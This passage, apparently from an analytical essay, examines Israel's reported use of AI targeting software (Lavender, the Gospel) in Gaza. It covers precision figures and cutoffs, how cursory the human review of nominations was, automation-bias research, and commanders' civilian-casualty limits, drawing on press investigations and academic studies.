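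The training data may have widened the definition of a Hamas operative before any officer set the cutoff. A source who had worked with the data science team behind Lavender said that the team trained the software partly on employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. He objected that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers. Mislabelling these workers affects other people too, because the software looks for people who resemble its training examples. If a rescue worker is labelled an operative, that worker's calls to ambulance crews and police stations become part of the pattern, and the software can give high scores to thousands of other people whose work involves similar calls. Raising the cutoff would not remove this error, because some of the people with the highest scores could be civilians who resemble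 those in the training set.

A marked person still had to be added to a tracking program, such as Where's Daddy?, before the army could attack them at home. The sources said that in the first two weeks of the war, before the army extended tracking to everyone on Lavender's list, officers added several thousand people: members of Hamas's elite Nukhba unit, Hamas anti-tank operatives, and anyone who had crossed into Israel on 7 October. One officer recalled adding about 1,200 people on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. He later thought this a serious decision, and said such decisions were not made at high levels.

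### What "90 percent" could measure

Before the blanket approval of Lavender, intelligence staff drew a random sample of people the software had already picked out. According to Abraham's sources, a check of this sample found that the system had correctly identified an affiliation with Hamas in 90 percent of cases. This figure is the system's precision, the share of its nominations that were right. At that rate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people Lavender marked were marked wrongly.

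That number counts people on a list, and nobody has published how many of them the army attacked. It is also uncertain because the staff checked only a sample. If they checked 300 names, for example, the usual 95 percent margin for accuracy runs from about 86.6 to 93.4 percent, or between roughly 2,400 and 5,000 wrong names out of 37,000. A larger uncertainty is that the check applied only to the cutoff in use at the time. If the list reached its peak because officers later lowered the cutoff, the share of errors was probably above 10 percent by then.

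The result also depends on what the staff counted as correct. By Abraham's account, they checked for affiliation with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's ministries and police. If they used the same loose definition as the training data, they would have counted a civil defence worker as a correct identification. Abraham reads the result more narrowly, as showing that 10 percent of the targets were not members of the military wing at all. The true share of non-fighters could be higher if some of the other 90 percent were affiliated only with Hamas's civilian side. An outside test would need a stated definition and evidence that did not come from the same phone records as the score.

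The figure also leaves out the militants whom Lavender missed, and its meaning is easy to confuse with other kinds of accuracy. Take an invented territory of 2.2 million people, of whom 30,000 are militants. Its army has software that flags 90 percent of the militants and only 1 percent of everyone else. The software flags 27,000 militants. But 1 percent of the other 2,170,000 people is 21,700, so the list has 48,700 names and only about 55 percent of them are militants:

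27,000 / (27,000 + 21,700) ≈ 0.55

The same software classifies almost 99 percent of the population correctly, because nearly everyone is a civilian and it does not flag most civilians. An officer could truthfully be told that it was "99 percent accurate", or that it "catches 90 percent of militants", even though nearly half the names on its list were wrong. To reach 90 percent precision while catching the same 27,000 militants, it could flag no more than 3,000 civilians, or about one in 720.

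The table adds two stricter cutoffs to the invented case. All the rates are assumptions, chosen to show how changing the cutoff can affect the list.

| Cutoff | Militants flagged | Others flagged | Names on the list | Share who are militants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 15,000 (50%) | 1,085 (0.05%) | 16,085 | 93% |
| Middle | 22,500 (75%) | 4,340 (0.2%) | 26,840 | 84% |
| Low | 27,000 (90%) | 21,700 (1%) | 48,700 | 55% |

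Moving from the middle cutoff to the low one adds 21,860 people, about four in five of whom are not militants. People added by lowering the cutoff are less likely to be militants than those on the list as a whole, so a sample taken before the change would understate the error rate among them. This would fit B.'s recollection that police and civil defence workers appeared when the army used a broader definition.

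War can also make a model less accurate even if the cutoff stays the same. Frequent changes of phone and address reportedly raised a person's score, but by early 2024 almost everyone in Gaza had fled home at least once, and people were losing phones or giving them away. A trait that might once have helped identify militants had become common among civilians. The army could have retrained the software to account for this, but RUSI found no indication of any process for correcting the model during operations. Abraham's sources said the army had also stopped checking whom it had killed in strikes on junior targets, which removed one way to learn about errors.

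One source defended the approach by saying that "mistakes were treated statistically". An officer might not know whether Lavender was right about a particular man, but knew that it was usually right. The argument would be stronger if the army had compared Lavender's errors with those of analysts working by hand, but none of the accounts gives an error rate for the older method. Even if Lavender's rate was lower, it could have produced more wrongful nominations, because the old list had only a few dozen names. If all 50 names on such a list had been wrong, there would still have been far fewer wrongful nominations than 3,700.

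### The Gospel and the pace of production

Much less is public about how the Gospel works. The IDF says the Gospel combines separate datasets to find objects worth an analyst's attention. The Washington Post investigation in the NZ Herald describes software, built on hundreds of predictive algorithms, that lets soldiers search a store of data known as "the pool". The algorithms process intercepted communications, satellite footage and social networks, and produce coordinates for tunnels, rockets and other military targets. A former military leader who had worked on the systems said image recognition could find small changes, such as signs of a buried rocket launcher, in years of satellite pictures and cut a week's work to 30 minutes.

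Accounts differ on how the Gospel relates to Lavender. Abraham describes the Gospel as a system for buildings and Lavender as one for people, while The Jerusalem Post's summary of the Washington Post investigation describes the Gospel as an umbrella system that takes in estimates from various algorithms. If those estimates include scores for people, a wrong score could lead the Gospel to nominate that person's house by mistake. Human Rights Watch infers that the Gospel probably also uses positive-unlabelled learning. No source gives a precision figure for the Gospel.

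The software is best known for the number of targets it reportedly produced. An unnamed source in +972's November 2023 investigation, quoted by Common Dreams, said that the army had at times created 50 targets a year in Gaza and could now produce 100 in a day. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, also said in an interview quoted by Rocking Robots that the army's Targeting Directorate had generated 100 new targets a day during the May 2021 fighting. He was describing a unit of several hundred officers and soldiers who used AI, so the software alone does not account for the increase.

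Other official figures suggest a much smaller rise than the jump from 50 targets a year to 100 a day, which would be a 730-fold increase if the army kept up that pace for a year. In JNS's *IDF identifies ‘as many targets in a month as it did in a year’* (2022), Kochavi claimed that a month now produced as many targets as a year once had, a twelvefold increase. The Jerusalem Post reported that the target bank unit found and approved about 10 targets in 10 days before 2019 and about 100 afterwards, a tenfold increase. All these figures support the claim that production became faster, but they may not be comparable, since some may describe a quiet year and others an intense 11-day operation, and some may count targets that software suggested rather than ones an officer approved.

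In the 2023 war the army struck targets faster still. According to a senior intelligence official in The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uses AI to strike over 11,000 terror target in Gaza* (2023), it had hit more than 11,000 by early November, around 400 a day. The official credited both AI and hundreds of intelligence officers. Some of these targets came from the bank the army had built before the war, so the total does not measure the Gospel's output. Ynet's *Seek and destroy* reported that the scale of the war had surprised the Targeting Directorate, because Military Intelligence had never rehearsed a full war against Hamas.

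The military's language about the tool has changed. A November 2023 post on its website, quoted by The Washington Times (2024), described "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace". The IDF later said that the tools cannot generate targets on their own. Both statements could be true if an analyst has to approve the targets, but the earlier one presents speed as the main benefit. The source quoted by Common Dreams said that the system was "like a factory" and that the army judged its staff by the number of targets they generated.

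### The reasons a likeness score can carry

The tracking condition requires a system's behaviour to change when the relevant human reasons change. A likeness score can meet this condition only for facts that leave a trace in the data and that the software has learned to give weight to.

Suspected membership is the reason for targeting that the software can track best. If a man joins Hamas's military wing and starts calling its members, his score should rise, and if he had never joined, it would probably have stayed low. But the software responds to the calls, not the membership. Abraham's sources said that it sometimes flagged police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, and people who had the same name and nickname as an operative. These errors resemble those of a classifier that seemed to recognise wolves but was detecting snow.

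Present conduct is harder to infer from a score. One source asked whether someone who had left Hamas still counted as an operative, and called the boundary vague. A man who quit six months ago but still speaks to the same friends and lives at the same address might keep almost the same score. His score would also stay high while he was asleep or looking after his children, because it was never meant to show what he was doing at the time. Whether the law requires current fighting or only membership is a separate question. A score could reflect recent behaviour if the army gave the system recent and relevant information, and the IDF says that it updates the database regularly, but the publicly named features mostly describe a person's contacts and habits.

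The system can fail when a phone changes hands. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a target gave his phone to a son, an older brother or a stranger, whom the army then bombed at home with his family. The phone's history still pointed to the original owner, so nothing in it would lower the score. To detect the change, the software would need some sign of the new user, such as a different voice, and an instruction to count that sign against the identification. Human Rights Watch adds that phone location data cannot reliably show where a particular person is. Officers in *NAZA* described an even weaker link between a phone and a person. According to Balmer, they said that the words "daddy's home", picked up on a child's phone, would be enough to trigger a strike.

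How the software scores someone with a civilian role in Hamas depends on choices people made before it ran. If the people training it used only fighters as examples of operatives, and had reliable examples of civil servants for comparison, it might learn to tell the two groups apart at least some of the time. Counting civil defence workers as operatives would teach it to ignore the difference. Human Rights Watch sees a wider danger in Israel's broad legal definitions of terrorism. The military has banned Palestinian human rights groups in the West Bank as terrorist organisations, and similar definitions in the training data would lead the software to treat links with such groups as suspicious.

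B. said he nonetheless trusted a statistical mechanism after 7 October more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, because "the machine did it coldly". A fixed formula does give the same score to the same data, which is a real advantage over a grieving analyst. This consistency protects people only if the cutoff and the definition of an operative also stay fixed. By B.'s own account, both changed, and the people changing them were under pressure to find more targets.

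## What the human reviewers did

The reviewer was the first person who could notice that Lavender had put a particular man on the list by mistake. Officers who did this work and the military disagree about how closely reviewers checked.

### Two accounts of the same check

B., the senior officer who described the shifting cutoff, told Abraham that he spent about 20 seconds on each name and went through dozens a day. At first he and his colleagues checked that the machine had not made a mistake. Later they checked only that the person was a man, which B. said they could quickly tell from the voice. The army assumed that Lavender had probably made a mistake if it picked a woman, because Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, have no women in their military wings. If the voice was male, B. could approve the target, and the strike then depended on the estimate of civilian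 deaths. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Other sources said that nobody required them to check why Lavender had picked someone or to look at the raw intelligence.

The IDF's stated procedure is much fuller, with an analyst and a separate approving officer. It binds every officer in the Intelligence Directorate. The analyst must establish that a person belongs to an organised armed group or takes a direct part in hostilities, and cannot treat him as a target solely because he is in the Lavender database. The rule against relying solely on the database is weak on its own, because a male voice is technically a second piece of information. But the IDF told the Guardian that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition. B.'s check would fail this stricter standard, since a voice cannot show that someone belongs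 to an armed group.

Two American newspapers later found that practices ranged from those in one account to those in the other. For *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), the New York Times interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials. At least eight officers said that verification varied from unit to unit. Some units confirmed that a man was a militant only after overhearing him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said that other units required only that Lavender had listed him.

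The Washington Post investigation in the NZ Herald reported that vetting a recommended target took from three minutes to five hours. Two people said the army had required two pieces of human intelligence to validate a Lavender prediction and cut this to one at the start of the war. A soldier said poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating the prediction. Another person said that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male. This closely matches B.'s account, so the claim no longer rests on Abraham's reporting alone, though the same person may have spoken to both journalists.

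### Whether both accounts can be true

Christopher Elliott, a war crimes researcher writing in Opinio Juris, proposed that the military was describing how the process was designed, while the officers were describing how people used it. This fits most of the military's statements, which refer to procedures and directives. But the military also told the New York Times that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied solely on Lavender, which is a claim about practice and conflicts with what the three officers said.

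The safeguard also works only if superiors can tell what an analyst relied on. According to the Washington Post's sources, reports to senior leaders did not show whether a finding came from a person or an algorithm. One former senior official was not sure that even the people preparing the reports knew. An analyst's immediate superior may have known more, but none of the officers describes a case in which a superior sent back a name because of what the analyst had relied on.

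Timing could explain some of the disagreement. B. said checks became less thorough as officers gained confidence in the system, and Abraham's sources said that by April 2024 the army had stopped mass-producing junior targets for strikes on homes. The military's fullest description of its procedure dates from June 2024 and refers to the regulations then in force. An officer remembering October 2023 and a spokesperson describing the following summer could both be accurate. But the military does not offer this explanation in that description or in its reply to the Guardian. In both, it presents independent examination as a general requirement, with no exception for the war's opening weeks.

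The target's rank probably explains more. One of Abraham's sources defended the use of Lavender's lists by arguing that an officer's time was worth spending only on senior commanders. Kingsley similarly reports that several elite units had more time to find small numbers of senior leaders, while most units, particularly those in infantry divisions preparing to enter Gaza, had very little time to build a much longer list of low-ranking militants. An intelligence officer quoted in Ynetnews' *'The mission will be completed'*, an article about a unit that hunts participants in the 7 October attack, described months of work on a single target. Just before the strike he had to verify that the man was still there, and the missile went in through a particular window.

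The army could therefore review a target carefully, and did so for some of the people it most wanted to kill. On the available evidence, the army's description is probably accurate for many senior targets and for the stricter units, but inaccurate for at least some units reviewing junior targets in the autumn of 2023. Nobody has published how many of the 37,000 people on Lavender's list received the short check, the longer check or no check.

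The IDF has also questioned who the *NAZA* witnesses are, saying in September 2026 that nobody could verify their service or roles. It later described them as junior intelligence personnel, according to i24NEWS's *'The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts'* (2026). But junior staff would have done much of the reviewing and would know how long it took.

### What makes a review more than nominal

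An approval is nominal if it is formally required but would hardly ever change the outcome. In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) write that for approval to be more than nominal, a person must be able to assess whether the software's inferences are true, form a considered judgement about its advice, foresee the likely effects of acting on it, and filter out bad advice. Nadibaidze adds, in *Do AI Decision Support Systems 'Support' Humans in Military Decision-Making*, that having a human present guarantees none of this, and that reviewers need time and space to deliberate.

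A reviewer needs authority to refuse, information beyond the score, enough time, the competence to judge that information, and freedom from any penalty for refusing. None of these can make up for the lack of another. For example, an expert with enough time and the whole file has no control over the decision if she cannot refuse, and even an officer with full authority has to guess if the score is all he sees.

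**Information.** The target's sex adds information to the score, but it reveals an error only when the target is a woman. Suppose that 3,700 of the 37,000 names are wrong, as the army's own sample check implied, and that 10 percent of the wrong names are women. (The second figure is invented.) A perfect check of sex would remove 370 names, leaving 3,330 wrong names on a list of 36,630, or about 9.1 percent instead of 10 percent. The reviewers would have changed the outcome for one name in a hundred. Even if half the wrong names were women, the check would pass 1,850 wrongly listed men.

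The check also did little to detect phones that had passed to someone else, which B. thought was the most common error. It would catch a phone now used by the target's wife, but not one used by his brother or adult son. Under the counterfactual test, B.'s approval depended on whether the voice was male. Nothing in the check as B. described it would have changed the answer if the man on the phone had been a civilian instead of a fighter.

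Better information was often available. The Washington Post's sources said that an analyst could double-click on a prediction to see the data behind it. The officers who waited to hear a man discuss his role in the military wing used evidence that bore directly on his membership. The strength of a check therefore depended mainly on what each unit required.

**Authority.** Reviewers could evidently reject a woman, but it is less clear whether they could reject a man because the evidence looked weak. Abraham's sources said that, once the army had approved sweeping use of the list, it essentially asked them to treat Lavender's decision that someone was a militant as an order. Tal Mimran, a former IDF legal adviser cited by Opinio Juris, says lawyers and commanders do at times reject machine-proposed targets and send them back. Those rejections come at a later stage than the reviewer's, and no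 source gives a refusal rate for either stage. Fairly junior officers could add many people to the tracking system, as the one who added about 1,200 did, but there is no comparable account of anyone removing names because of doubts.

**Competence.** The military says that only trained and authorised analysts identify targets. The soldier who spoke to The Washington Post described poorly trained users in the Gaza division, and three other people told the newspaper that Unit 8200 had cut Arabic specialists before the war as it hired more engineers. An internal audit found that some Arabic-language software misunderstood key slang. A reviewer who knew Arabic well could catch such a mistake by listening to the call, but someone reading an automatic translation might not. Competence hardly mattered for the check B. described, because recognising a male voice takes no expertise.

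**Penalties.** No officer in these accounts describes being punished for rejecting a nomination, but an officer could still see that refusing was bad for his standing. Five officers told the New York Times that many of their colleagues had been encouraged to propose a certain number of targets each day, and B. recalled superiors shouting for more. A soldier quoted in The National's *Naza review Israeli testimonies expose machinery of killing in Gaza* (2026) remembered an atmosphere in which nobody objected and only completing the mission mattered. A mistaken approval carried little personal risk. By December 2024, Kingsley could identify only two officers whom the army had fired over the air campaign, both for a drone strike that killed foreign aid workers.

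### How much time a review would have taken

At 20 seconds a name, reviewing 37,000 people takes 740,000 seconds, or about 206 hours. At one hour a name, it takes 37,000 hours, which is 180 times as long. Whether an army can spend an hour on each name depends on how many people it has. The Washington Post reported that about 300 soldiers staffed the "target factory" around the clock early in the war. The table is calculated as if each of them worked 12 hours a day and did nothing except review names from Lavender.

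| Time per name | Total hours of work | Time needed by 300 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 | 41 minutes |
| 3 minutes | 1,850 | About half a day |
| 1 hour | 37,000 | About 10 days |
| 5 hours | 185,000 | About 51 days |

The real soldiers had other work, including reviewing targets from the Gospel, and some may not have been qualified to review people as targets. The list also changed constantly, and 37,000 names was its peak. Even so, an organisation of this size could have spent an hour on each name if it had been willing to wait some weeks. Spending five hours on each would have required a much longer delay or a much shorter list.

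At the 20 seconds per name that B. reported, checking sixty names would take 20 minutes, so a reviewer who handled dozens a day did not spend most of the day on this check. He may have had many other duties, but the check was short mainly because the protocol required him to confirm only one fact, and a longer check would have slowed the supply of targets. B. himself said the reason was to save time.

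Amoroso and colleagues call this induced scarcity of time and contrast it with inherent scarcity. Officers warned of a nuclear attack have very little time, whatever their superiors want, because a missile usually takes less than 30 minutes to arrive. In Gaza, the pressure reportedly came from commanders who expected people to keep up with the software. The software produced more nominations than people could examine closely. Commanders then treated human examination as the bottleneck, simplified it, and rewarded output. Faster software thus left less time for each decision, although in principle it could have freed analysts to spend longer on the difficult cases.

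Their evidence for this sequence comes from two of Abraham's investigations, which may describe different teams. The complaint that the army judged its staff by the number of targets concerned the Gospel in 2023, and the 20-second check concerned Lavender in 2024. The independent reports of daily target numbers and reduced corroboration make it more plausible that reviewers faced both, but they do not show that every reviewer did.

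One of Abraham's sources gave the military case for speed, saying that in war there is no time to incriminate every target. That argument applies well to a rocket crew about to fire, but less well to a low-ranking man asleep at home, whom the army could have attacked the following week if a longer check had confirmed who he was. E. recalled that the army soon stopped bombing such people, mainly to save munitions. If so, it could also have waited for a better check. But during a delay, some of the men would have moved, gone underground or joined the fighting once ground troops entered Gaza.

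Lawyers may also have had too little time to review targets. Elliott calculated from the air force's announcements that it struck about 36 targets an hour during the first 100 hours of the campaign. He guessed that about ten military lawyers were on targeting duty at once, which would give each lawyer about 17 minutes per target. He thought this was too little for diligent review. A former military lawyer named Cox objected in a comment on the article that not every target file needs a lawyer. Cox had taken part in thousands of these legal reviews and had sometimes prevented civilian deaths by raising concerns, but he considered a legal review of every file good practice only when circumstances allow. Some of the early targets also came from a bank that analysts had vetted before the war. Elliott's estimate is therefore a reason to ask how the army used its lawyers, but not evidence that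 they approved targets without looking.

### Automation bias and the experiments

Many commentators explain the short reviews by automation bias, the tendency to defer to software despite signs that it is wrong. Amoroso and colleagues connect it to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, automatic judgement and slow, analytical judgement. Under time pressure, people tend to accept their fast judgement. A name on a screen is easy to see, while the evidence that would clear the man takes effort to find. The name also acts as an anchor, a starting point from which later judgements do not move far. Blame adds to the effect, because an officer who wrongly overrides the machine is personally at fault, while one who accepts its advice can blame the machine.

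*Can AI behave ethically during military crises?* (Johnson, 2026) discusses the same risk in strategic decisions. Neither Johnson nor Amoroso and colleagues ran experiments, and the experiments others have run produced mixed results.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran one of the largest studies of automation bias, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft and could change their answers after receiving advice from a human or an AI system. Those who knew the least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust the machine. Those with a little more knowledge relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. If soldiers behave the same way, a short introduction to a tool could leave them more prone to over-reliance than no introduction.

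*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Colin Holbrook, Daniel Holman and colleagues, describes an experiment closer to the work of a targeting officer. In two simulations of drone warfare, several hundred participants saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then classified one of the images without its mark and decided whether to fire. A robot then gave random advice, and the participants could reconsider. When the robot disagreed with them, they reversed their decision in most cases. Their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent, the level expected from guessing.

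Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), found that people were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. They ran three experiments in the Netherlands with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, the last group being civil servants. In the second experiment, people followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the person concerned, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. If reviewers of targets in Gaza had a similar habit, they would accept a young man's name more readily than an old man's, even if the evidence were equally poor.

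These results apply only partly to Gaza. The participants were mostly civilians who knew that nobody would die. Real reviewers had more training, at least in some units, but they also had to contend with anger, tiredness and superiors, so it is hard to say whether they would defer to the system more or less than the participants did. The advice also differed in quality. The 20-point loss of accuracy in the drone experiment cannot serve as an estimate for Lavender, because following a robot that answers at random is plainly a mistake, while following a system that has been right nine times in ten is often reasonable when a reviewer knows nothing else.

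A more basic difference is that participants in the experiments were free to reject the advice, and those who followed it against the evidence made an error of judgement. B. described a protocol under which he was to check one fact and approve. If he followed it, he was obeying orders, whatever he privately thought of the machine. His colleagues also knew that about one name in ten was wrong and deliberately accepted this for the sake of speed, so they had not missed the warning signs. Johnson recommends mandatory override mechanisms and training matched to the setting. An override would have changed little for B., who could already reject a name but was instructed to do so on only one ground.

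Automation bias is a better explanation where reviewers had real discretion. An Arabic speaker listening to an ambiguous call, who already knew that Lavender had marked the caller, could easily hear a remark about "the guys" as a reference to a Hamas unit. Commanders may also have shown this bias when they dropped checks on every later name because one sample had given a good result. An army could test for this bias in reviewers by giving them the same calls with and without Lavender's score and comparing their answers. It could also add names it knew to be wrong to the daily list and count how many the reviewers caught.

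## The casualty limits set by commanders

B. told Abraham that after a reviewer's approval, the bombing was still "subject to an examination of collateral damage". The expected number of civilian deaths had to fall within the casualty limit.

Soldiers use the acronym NAZA for both the number of civilians a strike is expected to kill and the number commanders allow, which has confused the argument about the film. The National's review describes a building whose destruction kills 15 civilians as "15 Naza", which is a count of deaths. The interviewee who recalled that "Twenty Naza became a benchmark" meant a limit. Columbia Journalism Review's *Collateral Damage* describes the number attached to each potential strike as the toll the army considers acceptable, while Balmer defines the term as expected casualties. A high estimate can be a reason to cancel a strike, whereas a high limit lets more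 strikes go ahead.

### The numbers and their dates

One of Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks of the war the army allowed up to 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and another said up to 15. They said these limits applied to every suspected junior militant, whatever his importance or age. They also said the army had accepted no civilian deaths when it assassinated low-ranking men in earlier operations. In this war, by their account, it approved more than 100 civilian deaths on several occasions to kill a battalion or brigade commander. Another source, D., recalled that the limit varied with the commander's rank.

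The New York Times investigation that Kingsley led traced the limit of 20 civilian deaths per strike to an order that the military leadership issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023. The order authorised mid-ranking officers to attack a wide range of targets, including the lowest-ranking fighters, within that limit. Reuters' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* (2024) noted that the army could now attack such men at home among relatives and neighbours, not only when they were alone outside. In previous wars with Hamas, according to The Jerusalem Post's summary of the same investigation, officers could usually strike only if they expected no civilian deaths. They could sometimes risk five, and on rare occasions ten.

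A second order, on 8 October, allowed the day's strikes to endanger no more than 500 civilians in total. That would have allowed 25 strikes at the full limit of 20 civilians each. The leadership removed the cap two days later. In November the army halved the per-strike limit for low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat.

| Period | Target | Reported limit on civilian deaths | Reported by |
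|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier wars with Hamas | Most targets | Usually none, sometimes 5, rarely 10 | Kingsley |
| From 7 October 2023 | Wide range, including junior fighters | 20 per strike | Kingsley |
| 8 to 10 October | All strikes together | 500 per day | Kingsley |
| First week | Junior militants | 15 per strike | B., in Abraham |
| After about a week | Junior militants | 5 per strike, later raised again | B., in Abraham |
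| From November 2023 | Junior militants posing no imminent threat | About 10 per strike | Kingsley |

The two chronologies do not match exactly. Kingsley reports no drop to five in October, and A. remembered a limit of 20 for most of his service. B.'s part of the army may have applied a stricter rule for a time, or he may have misremembered the dates. B. also said that in the first week officers "didn't really count people" in the houses, because they could not tell who was at home. If so, the limit of 15 did very little to restrain strikes that week.

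The limit of about 20 is nonetheless one of the better-supported claims about the war. Kingsley's team interviewed more than 25 people who had taken part in the targeting process, so its finding does not depend on Abraham's six officers. The film also includes at least one witness, though he may be one of the six. In a reply to the newspaper, quoted by Common Dreams, the military said only that its soldiers had always fought by lawful means and did not dispute the number. A senior officer told the newspaper anonymously that the leadership had changed the rules because it believed Israel's existence was under threat.

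Airwars, a British group that monitors civilian harm, documented 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people. Such strikes would be expected under a limit of 15 or 20, but the count cannot confirm the limit because it covers actual deaths, not the estimates officers saw.

Without a daily cap, a limit on deaths per strike does not stop total deaths from rising as the list of targets grows. In +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, Abraham recalled a source who reasoned that 40,000 militants would mean 40,000 private houses to bomb. At 20 deaths a house, the rules would in principle have allowed 800,000 deaths. That theoretical maximum is more than ten times the number of deaths that Gaza's health authorities have counted in the whole war.

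### Ceiling or standing permission

Like Israel, the United States has attached such numbers to strikes. Its forces estimate collateral damage beforehand, according to a PBS interview with Abraham, and they had a "non-combatant casualty value" in the campaign against Islamic State. Abraham cites General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander in that campaign, who said in 2021 that he needed special permission from the head of US Central Command for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians. The value was typically zero when the target was a low-level commander. Gersten said it would have been 30 for Osama bin Laden.

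In the American system, the casualty limit marks how far an officer's own authority extends. He must ask a superior to approve a strike above the limit, and he still has to decide whether a strike within it is worth the deaths. Zehavi (2026), a reserve officer who helped design the Israeli army's target approval procedures, describes the Israeli estimate similarly in *The Truth Behind the Film "Naza" (Collateral Damage)*. Zehavi writes that the planning chart shown in the film helps determine whether to strike, who may approve the strike, with what munitions and under what conditions. The order of 7 October also fits this description, because it gave mid-ranking officers an authority they could have declined to use.

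The officers Abraham interviewed described a standing permission for civilian deaths. One of them, A., said that anyone who had worn a Hamas uniform in the past year or two could be bombed with 20 civilian deaths "even without special permission". He said the army's international law department had never before given such sweeping approval. According to the sources, nobody weighed the value of killing the target in each strike against the lives of the people who would die with him.

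The same order could be described as a ceiling on authority or as a standing permission. Suppose a junior fighter is at home, the estimate is 12 civilian deaths, and the limit is 20. If the limit is a ceiling, the officer has to ask whether killing the fighter justifies 12 deaths, and may refuse. If it is a standing permission, he need not ask, because the estimate is below the limit. The military's statement that no directive granted automatic authorisation for a fixed number of deaths concerns what the order said. Abraham's sources are better evidence of how officers read it.

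### Estimating who was inside

Before this war, Abraham's sources said, intelligence staff spent a lot of time verifying how many people were in a house and recorded the number in the target's file. After 7 October they mostly relied on the software that scaled down each house's pre-war population, a figure based on the size of the building and a list of who lived there:

estimate = pre-war residents × (1 − share of the neighbourhood that left)

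If 25 people used to live in a house and half the district's residents have left, the estimate is 12.5. One source recalled fractional figures like this. Kingsley's team likewise found that the army often assessed risk from phone use across a wider neighbourhood, without extensive surveillance of the building itself. The newspaper called this a "crude statistical model", a phrase that Nukta's *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* repeats.

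An average of this kind can be right for a district and wrong for almost every house in it, because families tend to leave or stay together. Suppose ten houses each had ten residents, and five of the houses are now empty while the other five are still full. The software counts five people in each house. Its total of 50 is correct, but each house contains either ten people or none.

The method of choosing targets made this error worse. The army bombed a junior militant's house when tracking software signalled that he had come home, and a man is more likely to come home to a house where his family still lives. In the example, most alerts would therefore come from the five full houses, each with ten people inside when the software counts five. The limit of five that B. described would allow each of these strikes, although twice that number would die. The software would overcount in some cases,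 as when a man returned alone to a house his family had left. But displaced relatives and strangers were also moving in with families who had stayed, and they did not appear on the pre-war list. One source said that his unit had bombed a house without knowing that several families were hiding in it. He said the army knew that such errors could happen and used the model because it was faster.

An interviewee in *NAZA* describes what sounds like a much more precise tool. According to Ynet's *IDF rejects NAZA claim it approved Gaza strike risking 500 civilian deaths* (2026), he recalled a map of the neighbourhood on which staff could select a building and see how many people a strike might harm, along with detailed information about the residents of particular apartments. This is compatible with the cruder account, because an army can know exactly who lived in an apartment in September and still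 have little idea who is sleeping there in November.

Zehavi, who draws on her service in Israel's Northern Command, which faces Lebanon, defends the use of evacuation figures. She writes that several desks in the Intelligence Directorate do nothing but track what share of the population has left an area after a warning, and that the army permits a strike on militants' infrastructure only once a high share has left and the estimate has dropped. This makes sense for a tunnel under a village, where a strike affects many houses and the average across them is roughly the right figure, but it is less suited to a single home. Zehavi concedes that intelligence is always partial and that strikes have often killed civilians the army did not know were there.

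Delays before strikes also caused errors. Kingsley's investigation and Abraham's account both report that the army sometimes struck targets several hours after last locating them. One of Abraham's sources said that officers sometimes checked the location again, and sometimes decided that the man had been there "in the last few hours, so you can just bomb". Three sources knew of a case in which the army bombed a family's home and the target turned out to be elsewhere. In such a case, any civilian deaths that the limit allowed for the sake of killing a militant did not achieve that aim.

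The army could have checked its estimates against the results. In previous wars, intelligence staff counted the civilians killed in an assassination, partly by listening to relatives' phone calls, but according to the sources, the army had dropped such checks for junior targets. Zehavi answers that an exact count in enemy territory is nearly impossible in real time, which is why the army estimates in advance. But even a rough check of a few dozen houses would have shown whether the software's estimates were usually too low.

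### Homes and unguided bombs

The number of people at risk depended first on where the army chose to attack. A. said that the army bombed militants in their homes "without hesitation, as a first option", because that was easier than finding them at a military site. Everyone in Gaza had a home, so software could automatically link each name to a house, and the tracking system Where's Daddy? showed when to strike. Officers copied names from the target lists into this system and waited to see whom they could kill, a practice that a source with knowledge of the process called "broad hunting".

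The military says that Hamas puts its fighters and weapons among civilians. In *Israeli Air Force pilot rejects NAZA claim* (Eichner, 2026), a reserve colonel who says he took part in thousands of strikes speaks of missiles in bedrooms and weapons in children's rooms. Abraham's sources agreed that Hamas ran tunnels under hospitals and schools and kept military assets near civilian buildings. But they said that many of the homes they marked contained no military activity, only a man the army believed was a militant. Hamas's choices can explain why a strike on a rocket in a bedroom endangers a family, but not why the army waited for a junior fighter to join his family before attacking him.

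Abraham cites UN figures showing that 6,120 of the people killed in the first month of the war died with relatives. They came from 1,340 families, an average of between four and five deaths in each, and made up more than half of all deaths that month. The figures do not show which strikes began with a tracking alert.

The choice of weapon also affected the toll. Three of the sources said that the army killed junior targets only with unguided bombs, to save more expensive ones. One of them, C., said, "You don't want to waste expensive bombs on unimportant people." An unguided bomb usually brought down the whole house, so the casualty estimate in effect counted everyone inside. A guided "floor bomb", which limits the damage to part of a building, was too expensive to use on such men, so the army would not attack a junior militant in a high-rise building, which protected the families living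 there.

C. said that for a junior target, the only question was whether expected civilian deaths were low enough to permit an attack on the building. By his account, the estimate could stop a strike but did not lead anyone to choose a smaller bomb. Common Dreams' summary of the New York Times findings says the army made heavy use of 1,000- and 2,000-pound bombs and largely stopped firing warning shots, which had given civilians time to leave before a large strike.

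### Approvals in the hundreds

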